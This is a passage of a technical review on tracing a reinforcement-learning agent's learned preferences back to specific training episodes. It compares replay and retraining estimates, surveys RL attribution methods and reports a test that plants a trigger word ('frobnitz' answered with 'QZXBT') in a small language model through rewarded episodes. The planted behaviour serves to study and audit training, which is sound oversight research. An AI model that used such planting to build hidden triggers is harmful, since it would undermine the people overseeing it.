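$$\ell_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \ell_t + \eta\, w_t R_t / p_t & \text{after choosing arm 1} \\ \ell_t - \eta\, w_t R_t / (1-p_t) & \text{after choosing arm 0} \end{cases}$$

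Here $\ell_t = \ln(p_t/(1-p_t))$ is the log-odds of arm 1, $\eta$ the learning rate, $w_t$ the weight of the round and $R_t$ the reward. In normal training, a reward of 1 for arm 1 raises its log-odds by $\eta/p_t$, so a success has a larger effect when the learner was unlikely to choose that arm. A reward of 0 leaves the log-odds unchanged.

Let the learning rate be 0.5 and the starting probability 0.5. Arm 1 always pays 1, arm 0 never pays, and in round 1 the learner picks arm 1. With normal training:

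1. The log-odds rise from 0 to $0.5/0.5 = 1$, so $p_2 = 1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$.
2. With probability 0.731, the learner picks arm 1 again. The log-odds rise by $0.5/0.731 = 0.684$ to 1.684, and the final probability is 0.843.
3. With probability 0.269, it picks arm 0, earns nothing and stays at 0.731.
4. The expected final probability is $0.731 \times 0.843 + 0.269 \times 0.731 = 0.813$.

If the learner ignores round 1:

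1. The probability stays at 0.5.
2. With probability 0.5, the learner picks arm 1 in round 2. The log-odds rise from 0 to 1, and the final probability is 0.731.
3. With probability 0.5, it picks arm 0 and stays at 0.5.
4. The expected final probability is $0.5 \times 0.731 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.616$.

The recollection effect of ignoring round 1 is the difference between the two, −0.198 before rounding.

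For a replay, we keep the recorded choice in round 2 and recompute only the updates:

| Recorded choice in round 2 | Chance of this log | Final probability with round 1 | Without round 1 | Replay effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.731 | 0.843 | 0.731 | −0.112 |
| Arm 0 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.500 | −0.231 |

The average replay effect is $0.731 \times (-0.112) + 0.269 \times (-0.231) = -0.144$, which leaves out about 27% of the recollection effect. An overseer would normally have only one log. If it was the more likely one, in which the learner picked arm 1 twice, the replay effect would be −0.112, a little over half of the recollection effect.

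The missing part comes from the choice in round 2. Without the first update, the chance of picking arm 1 again falls from 0.731 to 0.5, a drop of 0.231. For a learner that ignored round 1, picking arm 1 instead of arm 0 raises the final probability by 0.731 − 0.5, which is also 0.231. The product of the two is 0.053, which equals the gap between −0.198 and −0.144 up to rounding.

### The term that replay leaves out

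Rege proved that this split holds in general. Let $h$ be the history up to and including the episode, $c$ a possible continuation, $Q(c \mid h)$ its probability and $F(h,c)$ the final measurement it leads to. For a slight change in the episode's weight,

$$I_{\text{recollection}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[I_{\text{replay}} \mid h\right] + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c \mid h)\, F(h,c)$$

where $\dot{Q}$ is the rate at which each continuation's probability changes as the episode's weight rises. In words, the influence under recollection is the expected influence under replay plus a term for the shift in future data. The proof is the product rule of calculus. The expected result is a sum of probabilities times outcomes, and replay lets only the outcomes change.

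The second term is large only if the episode changes which experiments follow and those experiments lead to different final agents. If every line of work would have left the agent with the same preference, it doesn't matter which one the episode encouraged.

The theorem describes slight changes in weight, so it can understate the problem for a complete removal. In the bandit, a slight increase in the weight of round 1 raises the expected final probability at a rate of 0.154 per unit of weight. The shift in future data accounts for 0.022 of that, or 14%, compared with 27% for complete removal.

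### Why more replays don't help

Replaying the training on every log that could have occurred is not enough, in general, to recover the missing term. Even the richer information that Rege considered is not enough in general. It includes the original probability of every continuation and the replay result for each one at every possible weight.

The proof constructs a family of two-round environments. Training normally on round 1 leaves the learner in state 0, and ignoring round 1 leaves it in state −1. In round 2, the environment returns a 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the learner's state and $\gamma$ differs between environments. The final measurement is this outcome.

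In state 0 the probability is one half whatever $\gamma$ is, so all the environments produce the same logs equally often. On any fixed log the measurement is the recorded outcome, so every replay effect is zero. But if we ignore round 1 and let round 2 happen again, the chance of a 1 falls from 50% to 12% when $\gamma$ is 2 and rises to 88% when $\gamma$ is −2. No calculation from the logs and replays can tell these cases apart. We would need to find out how the environment responds to a learner that was never run, either by running that learner or by knowing how the environment works.

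### Opposite signs

Replay and recollection can even give different answers about whether an episode supported a preference. Rege proved this with the same bandit and larger steps. Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.25 for arm 1, picks it and earns a reward. The first learning rate is 0.275, just enough to raise the probability to 0.5, and the second is 1.5. In the proof, arm 0 gives a reward almost as reliably as arm 1, but the arithmetic is simpler if both always do.

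With round 1 included, the learner ends at 0.953 if it picks arm 1 next and at 0.047 if it picks arm 0, for an average of 0.5. Without round 1, it enters round 2 at 0.25. On the log where it picked arm 1, the success is now more surprising, so the update is larger and the learner ends at 0.993. On the other log it ends at 0.043. The average replay effect is +0.018, which would suggest that the first success slightly weakened the preference for arm 1. If the data were collected again without round 1, however, the learner would pick arm 1 only a quarter of the time, and the expected final probability would be $0.25 \times 0.993 + 0.75 \times 0.043 = 0.281$. The effect of removing round 1 is therefore −0.219, so the first success strongly supported the preference.

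Steps this large are extreme, but the situation is familiar. Two ideas are equally good, and the learner settles on whichever it happens to try at the right moment. Replay is least suited to this case because the recorded choices already reflect that accident of timing.

### Reweighting the recorded run

There is a way to compute a recollection effect from logged data if the model affects the future only through its own choices. Rege writes this condition as a product. For a research agent, let $x$ be the prompt, $a$ the proposal and $r$ the result:

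$$P(x, a, r \mid \text{history}) = D(x \mid \text{history})\; \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\; P(r \mid x, a, \text{history})$$

The weights $\theta$ appear only in the middle factor. When we compare the changed agent with the original one on the same continuation, the other two factors cancel. That leaves the ratio

$$\Lambda(c) = \prod_s \frac{\pi_{\theta'_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

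where $\theta'_s$ are the weights in round $s$ of an agent that ignored the episode and then trained on the same log. Weighting each replayed result by this ratio turns the average over replays into a recollection. In the first bandit, the ratio is $0.5/0.731 = 0.684$ if the learner picked arm 1 in round 2 and $0.5/0.269 = 1.859$ if it picked arm 0. The weighted average is $0.731 \times 0.684 \times 0.731 + 0.269 \times 1.859 \times 0.5 = 0.616$, the right answer without any new data.

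An agent whose prompts contain earlier results can still meet this condition, as long as the weights influence the prompts only through the recorded history. For example, if the software pastes the five best results into each prompt, the log determines the prompt completely. The condition fails if the agent also summarises its past work or grades its own results and nobody logs those steps. If the log includes them, they count as further choices with known probabilities.

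Setting an episode's weight to 0 removes only its update, so its result stays in the history and the software keeps pasting it into later prompts. This measures the episode's effect through the model's weights but not its effect as text the agent reads. Removing both effects would require deleting the result from later prompts and recomputing each proposal's probability under the edited prompts. The theorem doesn't cover this, but it is possible in principle when the rule for building prompts is known. However, a proposal that begins "building on the LayerNorm result" would be extremely unlikely under a prompt that doesn't mention that result, so the recorded run would contain little information about what the agent would have done instead.

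This is a problem of coverage, because the formula works only if everything the changed agent might do had some chance of happening in the original run. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every response a positive probability, so it meets this requirement in theory. One practical difficulty is that the formula averages over many continuations from the same history, and an overseer usually has only one. In the bandit, the single log with arm 1 gives $0.684 \times 0.731 = 0.5$ and the other gives 0.93, and neither is close to 0.616.

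The other difficulty is that the ratios multiply over all later proposals, up to 8,700 of them in the nanoGPT run. If the ratios vary independently and each typically differs from 1 by 1%, 100 reweighted runs are about as informative as 42 fresh ones. If each typically differs by 5%, matching one fresh run takes roughly three billion reweighted runs.

### Small learning steps

Replay is also a good approximation when learning steps are small. With a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the recollection effect in the first bandit is −0.025 and replay misses only 2.5% of it. Rege proved that, for bandits of this kind, the gap between the two influences is at most

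$$\frac{K\,(T-t)}{16c^3}\; \eta_t \sum_{u=t+1}^{T} \eta_u$$

where $T-t$ is the number of remaining rounds, $K$ is the steepest rate at which the target changes with the probability, and the probability stays between $c$ and $1-c$. The learning rates must also be no larger than $c/(1-c)$.

At a constant learning rate, this limit grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, so halving the step size while doubling the number of rounds does not lower it. The nanoGPT agent's choice between the two favoured ideas and everything else can be treated as such a bandit, with the probability of choosing a favoured idea as the target. The share of those ideas reached 93%, so $c$ is at most 0.07. With 68 rounds left, the limit falls below 0.01 only if the learning rate is below about 0.00011. At that rate the log-odds could move by at most 0.11 over the whole run, but they rose by 2.99. Replay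 might still do better than the guarantee, but the guarantee only covers runs in which hardly any preference forms.

Small weight updates are less likely to keep the agent's proposals stable when its prompts include earlier results. A tiny change in the weights can lead the agent to try a different experiment early on. If that experiment does well, its result appears in every later prompt and can change the proposals immediately, however small the learning rate is.

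### Following the effect for a few rounds

An intermediate option is to let the changed agent gather its own data for a limited number of rounds, $L$. After that, later proposals follow the original agent's probabilities, although the changed agent continues to learn from them. With $L = 0$ this is an average over replays, and with $L$ equal to all the remaining rounds it is a full recollection. Rege showed that the error is at most

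$$B \sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T} S_s \Delta_s \prod_{u=t+1}^{s-1} \rho_u$$

Here $B$ bounds the initial change in the weights, and $\rho_u$ bounds the factor by which the update in round $u$ stretches that change. $S_s$ bounds how strongly the data in round $s$ respond to the weights, and $\Delta_s$ bounds how much the expected final measurement depends on what happens in that round.

Suppose $S_s$ and $\Delta_s$ are constant. If every update shrinks a change to 80% of its size, following the effect for ten rounds removes about 89% of the possible error in a long run. If every update instead enlarges the change by 20%, almost all of the possible error over 68 rounds comes after the tenth round. The exponential drift that Schioppa and colleagues measured in neural networks suggests the second case is a real possibility.

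This approach also works less well when the prompt includes earlier results. An experiment from round 5 that is still in the prompt in round 60 can influence the agent directly, so its effect may not fade with time. The window would have to be much longer unless the software drops old results.

Every additional round also requires running real experiments. For the nanoGPT agent, one round takes about 430 GPU-hours. One rerun is rarely enough, because training varies so much by chance. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026), three runs of GRPO with identical settings produced the same behaviour in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. With that much variation, detecting an effect of five percentage points would take roughly 290 runs with the episode and 290 without it.

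### How large is the gap in experiments?

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in reinforcement learning, in *RL-IF*. They estimated influence with and without the shift in future data, then compared both estimates with retraining in which the changed model gathered new data. For two simulated walking robots, including the shift made almost no difference. The correlation with the true effects rose from 0.191 to 0.192 for one robot and stayed at 0.218 for the other. On FrozenLake, a small navigation game, including the shift raised the correlation from 0.461 to 0.687, though the first figure is uncertain because it varied widely between runs. The learning rate on FrozenLake was 50 times as high as for the walking robots.

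These tests covered only two rounds of training, so the changed model had just one chance to gather different data. Liu and colleagues' theory for longer runs assumes that the learning rate falls steadily, and they caution that a small sampling effect "need not hold universally". The effect could be larger when a preference grows over 68 rounds.

*Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studied a longer feedback loop. Three simulated users took turns correcting a simulated robot over 12 sessions, and the robot was retrained after each session. Because the users were programs, Pathak and Krishna could rerun the whole process without one of them and compare the result with a replay of the remaining sessions. When users took control of the robot, the replay came as close to the true rerun as training noise allowed. When users only nudged the robot, moving its action 30% of the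 way towards their own choice, the replayed robot was 1.5 to 1.7 times as far from the rerun robot as training noise would explain, and it kept too many of the removed user's habits.

A takeover records only the user's action, while a nudge records an action that is still 70% the robot's own, and the removed user had helped to shape the robot's behaviour. Pathak and Krishna tried rebuilding the nudges with perfect knowledge of what each user wanted, but this barely brought the robot's actions closer to those of the true rerun, because the removed user had also changed which situations the others corrected. A research agent's log is limited in the same way, since it cannot contain the results of experiments that only a different agent would have run. The comparison isn't exact, because the robot imitated the recorded actions, while GRPO reinforces or discourages the agent's actions according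 to their reward.

They also tested whether replay could identify who had taught the robot a behaviour. With six users, they ranked each user by the effect of removing that user in a replay. This ranking correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32 with the ranking from true reruns, and counting each user's relevant corrections did about as well. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the reruns. With one clearly harmful user among three, however, replay identified the right one in 85–95% of runs. An overseer might similarly be able to use replay to find one dominant cause, but not be able to trust its ranking of the others.

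### What an attribution claim has to specify

Rege argues that attribution papers often appear to disagree about accuracy when they are really measuring different things. A claim about an episode's influence has to specify separately what is removed, what happens to later data and which behaviour is measured.

For GRPO, even removing one episode can mean two different things. In the earlier group, with rewards of 0.318, 0.307, 0.307 and 0, the two ideas that changed nothing had advantages of 0.55. They keep those advantages if we only set the crash's weight to 0. If we instead delete the crash and recompute the group's mean and standard deviation, their advantages become −0.71, so training discourages them. Removal is ambiguous with fixed data too. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) compared three ways of deleting the same records and retraining a language model. The three methods produced different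 model weights, because deleting rows or repacking batches changes the computation for the remaining records.

An attribution study can replay the later data as recorded, collect it again with the changed model, or limit the number of rounds it covers. *D'BEAST* (2026) skips some of a driving agent's recorded updates and replays the rest exactly, and it states that this doesn't model how retraining would change the agent's exploration. Hu and colleagues avoid this choice by measuring influence only within one round, before the changed model has gathered any data.

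When we re-collect the data, we also have to decide whether to reuse the same random numbers. In the bandit, the effect of −0.198 compares averages over fresh random choices in round 2. Suppose instead that we know the learner picked arm 1 and reuse the random number behind that choice. Without round 1, the same number would have led to arm 1 again with probability 0.684, and the expected effect is −0.185. This value comes closer to describing how this particular run would have ended, while −0.198 describes how much the episode changed the odds.

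Attribution requires choosing when to measure a behaviour as well as which behaviour to measure. In a simulated moon landing, Liu and colleagues found training samples that looked harmful soon after the model learned from them but helped it in the long run. Similarly, an episode's influence on the agent's preference for LayerNorm, measured in log-odds, can have one sign one epoch after the experiment and the opposite sign at the end of training.

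### An early lucky result

Suppose that in epoch 2 a LayerNorm experiment did unusually well by chance. The agent then ran hundreds of similar experiments and finished with a strong preference for LayerNorm. Whether the lucky result caused the preference depends on the claim:

| What is removed | Later data | What is measured | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update from the lucky episode | None yet | Log-odds right after the update | The size of the first push |
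| The update from the lucky episode | The same episodes as before | Final log-odds | Small, because hundreds of similar episodes remain |
| The update from the lucky episode | New episodes | Final log-odds | Large if the agent would have explored something else |
| The update and the result's place in later prompts | New episodes | Final log-odds | Possibly larger, if the agent copies successes from its prompt |
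| All the later LayerNorm episodes | The other episodes as before | Final log-odds | Large if those episodes built the habit |

The third and fifth rows can both be right. Most of the agent's preference came from training on the later experiments, but the agent may have run them only because of the lucky episode. Adding the two effects would double-count what the lucky episode did through the later experiments, since its recollection effect already includes that.

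A long series of similar experiments doesn't by itself show that the first one mattered. In Si and colleagues' run, LayerNorm and checkpoint averaging already made up 40% of the proposals before training. If these ideas run more reliably than most, there would have been another success within the same group of 128, and the preference would probably have formed without any particular episode. An early accident can matter much more when the favoured idea is rare at first and its rivals are about equally good.

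Repeating the lucky experiment with new random seeds is a good first check because it takes only about 3.3 GPU-hours per repeat. If the gain disappears, the original result was luck, but its influence on the agent is still unknown. Measuring that influence requires repeatedly restarting the agent from the checkpoint before the episode, without the episode's update, and counting how often the preference returns. Each rerun would take up to about 28,000 GPU-hours.

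## Which attribution methods have been built for reinforcement learning, and what do they measure?

Rerunning an agent hundreds of times to measure one episode's influence would take more compute than most overseers have. Researchers have therefore built estimates for reinforcement learning that need less compute, mostly by adapting TracIn or unrolled differentiation. Most of these methods were designed to speed up training by scoring the data, dropping the harmful part and training on the rest. Scores that are good enough for filtering data can still be a poor guide to where a preference came from.

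### Scoring one round of data

Hu and colleagues avoid the problem of changing data by studying a single training round. Their agents learn with PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the model on it. The batch is fixed within a round, so it makes sense to ask which of its records moved the model in a given direction. A record is one step, such as a move in a game, together with its reward and advantage.

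They use two target functions. The action target is $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the log-probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The return target stands in for the total reward the agent collects, which is too noisy to use directly and depends on which model is playing:

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat{A}(s,a)\right]$$

The average runs over actions taken by the model at the start of the round, and $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage of each. This target rises when better-than-average actions become more likely and worse ones less likely. A record's score is then TracIn restricted to the round:

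$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_j, z_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the PPO objective for record $z_i$, and the sum runs over the round's updates that used the record. For the nanoGPT agent, a record would be a whole episode, and the action target would be the log-odds of proposing LayerNorm.

With the action target, Hu and colleagues followed how a simulated driver learned to slow down behind another car. The most influential records changed character in three phases:

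1. At first they were simply records in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the traffic looked like.
2. Later they came mostly from situations similar to the target, with another car close ahead.
3. Once the driver had almost finished learning, nearly all scores were close to zero and noise dominated the ranking.

If a research agent learns in the same way, its preference may have started in episodes from tasks quite different from the one where an overseer notices it.

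PPO estimates advantages with a second network that predicts future reward, and the predictions can be far off. Hu and colleagues checked the advantages in FrozenLake by playing on from the same position many times and averaging the results. With the return target, many of the most harmful records had an advantage with the wrong sign, so training had rewarded bad moves or punished good ones. GRPO has no second network, but a lucky experiment can also make an advantage wrong. The equivalent check is to repeat the experiments behind the worst-scoring episodes.

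Hu and colleagues then dropped harmful records in every round before updating the model. Across six simulated tasks, the agents needed 20–67% fewer training rounds to match standard training. Dropping records at random worked worse than standard training, so the benefit didn't come from using less data. On a 2.7-billion-parameter language model learning to avoid toxic text, the filter removed about half the responses and cut total training time to roughly a quarter.

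Even so, Hu and colleagues write that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation". We can't infer from a record's high score what the agent would have been like without that record. They say this is partly because of TracIn but mainly because the model and the data depend on each other.

### Following an effect into later rounds

*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* extends the scores across rounds by holding the later data fixed. It defines a record's effect as the result of replaying training without that record, and measures the effect on data from a later, better-performing model. It reports that its estimates correlate strongly with the results of actual retraining.

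Liu and colleagues write out such an estimate as a form of unrolled differentiation, which follows how later updates stretch or shrink the change from skipping a record. If the record entered training at update $k$ and training ended at update $n$, the predicted change in the target is

$$\nabla f(\theta_n)^\top A_n A_{n-1} \cdots A_{k+1}\, \frac{\eta}{b} \nabla \ell(z), \qquad A_j = I - \frac{\eta}{b} H_j$$

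where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $b$ the batch size, $\ell(z)$ the loss on the record and $H_j$ the sum of the Hessians for the batch at update $j$. In the one-weight model from earlier, every $A_j$ was simply 0.8. The full version of their method also adds a term for the shift in future data.

When the later data stayed fixed, these scores correlated highly over one to five rounds with the effect of actually removing data, and the correlation fell slowly as the number of rounds grew. TracIn, which ignores later updates, matched that effect over one round but not over longer periods.

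The predictions matched the measured effects much less closely when the retrained robots gathered new data, with correlations of about 0.2. Liu and colleagues removed random sets of 4,096 records, retrained 32 times without each set, and compared the average effect with the prediction. TracIn did worse, with correlations of 0.06 for the Ant robot and 0.14 for the HalfCheetah robot. On FrozenLake, where they removed single records, TracIn's correlation of 0.54 was higher than the 0.46 they got by following later updates without the data shift, though both figures varied a lot between runs.

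They also built a filter that trains the agent for up to five rounds, scores all the data, then goes back to the start and repeats the training without the most harmful records. With the filter, agents needed on average about 43% less data to reach the same performance as with standard training. The scoring and repeated training made each round take 62% to 128% longer. This would hardly matter for a research agent, because its experiments take far more computing time than the weight updates.

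### Methods for language models

A language model that learns to solve mathematics problems is more like a research agent than a walking robot is, because it writes long responses and receives a reward only at the end of each one. Three methods for this setting compare gradients but score different things.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, score problems rather than responses. The obvious way to score a problem is to have the current model answer it several times and compute the gradient, but in their tests generating answers took almost nine times as long as a gradient step. They instead reuse answers that the initial model wrote before training, and correct for how much more or less likely the current model is to write each token. The score of problem $s$ is

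$$\cos\left(\tilde{g}(s),\, \tilde{g}(\text{validation})\right)$$

where $\tilde{g}$ is a compressed gradient and the validation gradient comes from a small set of problems like those the model should get better at. Training uses the top tenth of the problems for a while, then scores all of them again.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.66 times fewer steps to reach the same accuracy as one trained on all the problems. After 1,000 steps, average accuracy on the targeted tests was 70.3% with the selected tenth, 69.4% with all the problems and 68.0% with a random tenth. The selection therefore affected accuracy, although the differences were small.

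Reusing old responses would save a research agent even more, since it would avoid new experiments as well as new text. But the nanoGPT agent had only one prompt, so there would be no others to rank it against. An overseer could use the method to find which of *AceGRPO*'s 134 tasks pushed an agent towards a habit, but not which experiment on that task did so.

Zhu and colleagues also found that compressing gradients into sketches can change which ones are nearest neighbours. An ordinary random projection recovered only about 13% of the closest tenth of neighbours, barely better than chance. Randomly dropping nine tenths of the gradient's coordinates before projecting raised this to nearly 80%. They suspect that the projection amplifies rounding errors and that dropping coordinates removes many of them. It would be wise to compare a few dozen sketches of research episodes with the full gradients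 before relying on them.

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, start from the effect of removing a training example on the final training reward. After several approximations, the score measures how well the example's gradient agrees with the average over all $n$ examples. In its simplest form this is

$$\nabla \ell_i \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla \ell_j$$

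In experiments, using these scores increased the agent's reward and made training converge faster. The method is built to target reward, so the score measures how much an example helps the agent earn reward, regardless of what preferences the agent develops during training.

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score individual responses, so their unit is the closest to an episode. They compute the gradient of the ordinary training loss on a set of good worked solutions, $\bar{g}_{\text{val}}$, and compare each response's PPO gradient with it:

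$$\text{Score}(z_i) = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(z_i) \cdot \bar{g}_{\text{val}}$$

The method drops responses with a negative score and weights the others in proportion to their scores. In tests on five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, it did significantly better than the baselines, which included standard PPO and GRPO, in 36 of 45 comparisons. The smallest model answered 46.1% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly with this method, compared with 40.3% with PPO.

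Shu and colleagues also looked at what the filter removes. Among responses with a correct final answer, those with negative scores more often contained faulty or nonsensical reasoning. This is evidence that the score reflects more than whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the model would have reasoned differently without those responses.

This method would be easy to adapt to a research preference. One could replace the worked solutions with a set of LayerNorm proposals and subtract the gradient for a set of rival proposals. The score would then estimate how much each episode pushed the agent towards LayerNorm in that round.

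### Removing an experience or only its penalty

When a failed experiment makes an agent less likely to pursue an idea, the cause could be the experiment itself or the way the developers scored the failure. *D'BEAST* separates these two causes for a simulated driver. The driver keeps a table with one value for each combination of situation and action, and picks the action with the highest value. Replaying the log of updates from the starting table reproduces the trained driver exactly, so no approximation is needed.

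The method first marks every update in which something went wrong, such as a collision or leaving the road. It then builds two altered drivers, one that skips those updates and one that keeps them but removes the penalty from the reward. On the full driving task, the original driver reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, and neither altered driver reached it from any.

In an earlier stage of training with a pedestrian, the original driver succeeded from 34 positions, the driver trained without the bad experiences from 32, and the driver trained without the penalties from 10. Keeping a dangerous experience without its penalty can be worse than deleting it, because the driver is still rewarded for the distance it covered before things went wrong.

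The method can also explain a single choice. At one junction, the driver braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead, and the value of braking left was higher by a margin of 6.14. In training episode 435, the driver had accelerated straight ahead from the same situation and left the road. Skipping the update from that experience changed the margin to −1.49, so the driver would have gone straight. Keeping the update but removing its penalty left a margin of 0.48. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the total effect of 7.63, and the rest of the experience accounts for 1.97.

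For 46 of 47 such choices, *D'BEAST* found that removing a small group of bad experiences, usually just one, or only their penalties, made the driver choose the alternative. Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the choice. Results for a language model are unlikely to be this clear, because every episode changes weights that all proposals share, whereas an experience in a table mostly affects its own entry. Many of the driver's choices were also close to ties, so a small change could easily reverse them.

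The distinction still matters for the nanoGPT agent. Si and colleagues in effect chose to penalize crashes by giving them a reward of 0, which is what an infinitely bad model would earn. In the earlier group of four, skipping only the crash's update leaves the other three advantages unchanged. If we instead keep the crash but give it the reward of the unmodified code, 0.307, the record-matching idea's advantage rises from 0.63 to 1.73, and the other three proposals all get −0.58. Training then reinforces the best idea almost three times as strongly and discourages the ideas that change nothing.

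If an agent's preference for safe ideas disappeared in a replay with milder scores for crashes, the developers could fix the reward without having to find particular episodes. To run this test with GRPO, they have to choose a substitute reward, because setting the crash's advantage to zero is the same as skipping the update.

Retraining is also feasible if one removes data in larger units. According to *D'BEAST*, Deshmukh and colleagues, in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023), group recorded trajectories into clusters and retrain an agent without each cluster. Their agent learns only from a fixed collection of recordings. For the nanoGPT agent, one could cluster the episodes by type of idea and run one replay without each cluster. This would take a few dozen runs instead of 8,700 and repeat no experiments. The result would show whether crashes of ambitious ideas mattered as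 a group, but not which crash mattered most.

Some agents keep old experiences in a buffer and train on them repeatedly. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates leave-one-out effects for such agents without retraining once per experience. The nanoGPT agent used each group of proposals only once, so this method doesn't fit it directly.

### What each score refers to

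| Method | What it removes | Later data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | One step's updates in a round | None yet | Probability of an action, or estimated return |
| *Non-Local Data Attribution* | One record | Same as recorded | Estimated return, judged on data from a better model |
| Liu and colleagues, full version | One use of a record | Estimated shift | Estimated return of the final model |
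| Tan and colleagues | One training example | No shift in the final score | Final training reward |
| Zhu and colleagues | One problem, with all its answers | Answers from the initial model | Performance on chosen problems |
| Shu and colleagues | One response | None yet | Probability of good worked solutions |
| *D'BEAST* | An update or only its penalty | Same as recorded | Which action the driver prefers |
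| Deshmukh and colleagues | A cluster of trajectories | Same fixed collection | The agent's decision |

Most of these methods measure how well the agent performs, but performance can improve while the agent's preferences become stronger, weaker or different. Researchers can usually adapt the methods to measure something other than performance, but the published evidence that they improve training would no longer apply, because it was based on measuring performance.

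### Why a good filter can be a poor explanation

A small group of proposals shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose an agent proposes LayerNorm 40% of the time, small changes 30% of the time and ambitious ideas 30% of the time. In a group of ten, the four LayerNorm experiments each earn 0.310 and the three small changes 0.307. One ambitious idea earns 0.318 and the other two crash. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the model have one adjustable number for each kind of idea. We can then score every episode twice, once by its agreement with the average gradient and once by its push on the log-odds of LayerNorm against everything else:

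| Episode | Advantage | Agreement with average gradient | Push towards LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm (four) | 0.50 | +0.09 | +0.45 |
| Small change (three) | 0.48 | +0.06 | −0.29 |
| Ambitious, best result (one) | 0.57 | −0.21 | −0.34 |
| Ambitious, crashed (two) | −2.00 | +0.73 | +1.20 |

The best experiment in the group is the only one with a negative score in the third column, because the average gradient points away from ambitious ideas, which usually crash. A filter based on that column would drop this experiment, and the update would then favour LayerNorm over ambitious ideas about 11% more strongly. The agent would crash less often and its average reward would rise, so the filter would appear to work even though it had strengthened the agent's preference. The small changes count as helpful even though they work against LayerNorm.

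This is close to what some of the methods do. Tan and colleagues score agreement with the average gradient, and Hu and colleagues' return target is nearly the same when the batch being scored is also the reference. A real network would partly distinguish the good ambitious idea from the bad ones, so the effect should be weaker.

A filter can also work with inaccurate scores. On Ant, TracIn's correlation with actual removal was 0.06, with a standard error of 0.10, so it may have had no predictive value. Yet Hu and colleagues' filter, which relies on TracIn scores, reduced the data needed by about 14% on Ant compared with standard training, and by 42% on HalfCheetah, where the correlation was only 0.14. The comparison is imperfect because the removal test covered two rounds and the filter scores one round at a time. But a filter discards many records at once, so it helps as long as they are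 harmful on average, whereas an overseer who wants to name the episodes behind a preference needs accurate individual scores.

Better training is still causal evidence about the discarded records as a group. If an agent trained with filtering gathers its own new data and outperforms agents trained with no filtering and with random filtering, removing those records must have helped. But this result only shows the effect on performance, and only for all the removals over many rounds taken together.

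To get the same kind of evidence about a preference, one would remove the episodes that rank highest for it, retrain the agent, and measure whether the preference falls further than after other removals. Removing random episodes is too weak a comparison, because high-ranking episodes often have large gradients, so removing them would change the agent in many ways. It is fairer to compare against removing episodes with gradients of similar size, since Nautiyal found that ranking training steps by gradient size alone did at least as well as the best targeted method in two of three runs.

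## Do the methods find the right episodes when the cause is known?

No published study appears to have traced a research agent's preference back to the agent's own experiments. Si and colleagues documented a strong preference but did not attribute it to episodes, and Foster and colleagues tested only frozen models. Research on language models trained by reinforcement learning comes closer, but Rege, reviewing this research, notes that several recent studies measure influence with local or method-specific proxies rather than by the effect on the final model.

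Testing an attribution method also requires knowing which episodes caused the behaviour. Nobody knows which ones made the nanoGPT agent favour LayerNorm, so nobody could tell whether an attribution was right. Researchers get around this by using known training examples to plant a behaviour in a model. The closest such test is BehaviorTrace, an open-source set of tools and experiments by Nautiyal. It checks whether attribution can find the episodes that taught a language model to write a nonsense word.

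### A nonsense word

Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". The training had two stages:

1. In 200 steps of ordinary supervised training, ten worked examples introduced the link between the two words. GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes now and then, and the model would hardly have written QZXBT by itself.
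2. In 1,000 steps of GRPO, the model answered four prompts per step, four times each. During the first 200 steps, the software picked about half of the responses at random and gave those that contained QZXBT a bonus reward of 8.

The known cause is the episodes with a bonus, roughly 1,500 of the 16,000 in a run. Nautiyal measured the behaviour with 20 new prompts that mentioned "frobnitz" without asking for QZXBT.

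To check whether the planted cause really produced the behaviour, Nautiyal retrained the model without the rewarded episodes in an earlier, closely matched setup where the bonus was available throughout GRPO. In three runs, this reduced the number of test prompts that produced QZXBT by seven, three and six out of 20. Removing the same number of other episodes at random made no difference in any run. In the first run, the model still wrote QZXBT on about 65% of the prompts after the rewarded episodes were removed, which Nautiyal attributes to the supervised examples. The rewarded episodes therefore explain only part of the behaviour, just as the nanoGPT agent's episodes explain only the rise from 40% to 93%.

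This check covers the rewarded episodes only as a group. The runs also predate the integrity checks that Nautiyal added. Those checks caught one run that had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed the records of both.

### The right steps but not the right episodes

In the first test, the software stored one gradient per training step. To grade a ranking, Nautiyal took as many top-ranked episodes as there were rewarded ones and counted the share that had really received the bonus:

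| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction compared with the target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracIn over several checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| A simplified version of TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Gradient size alone, with no target | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
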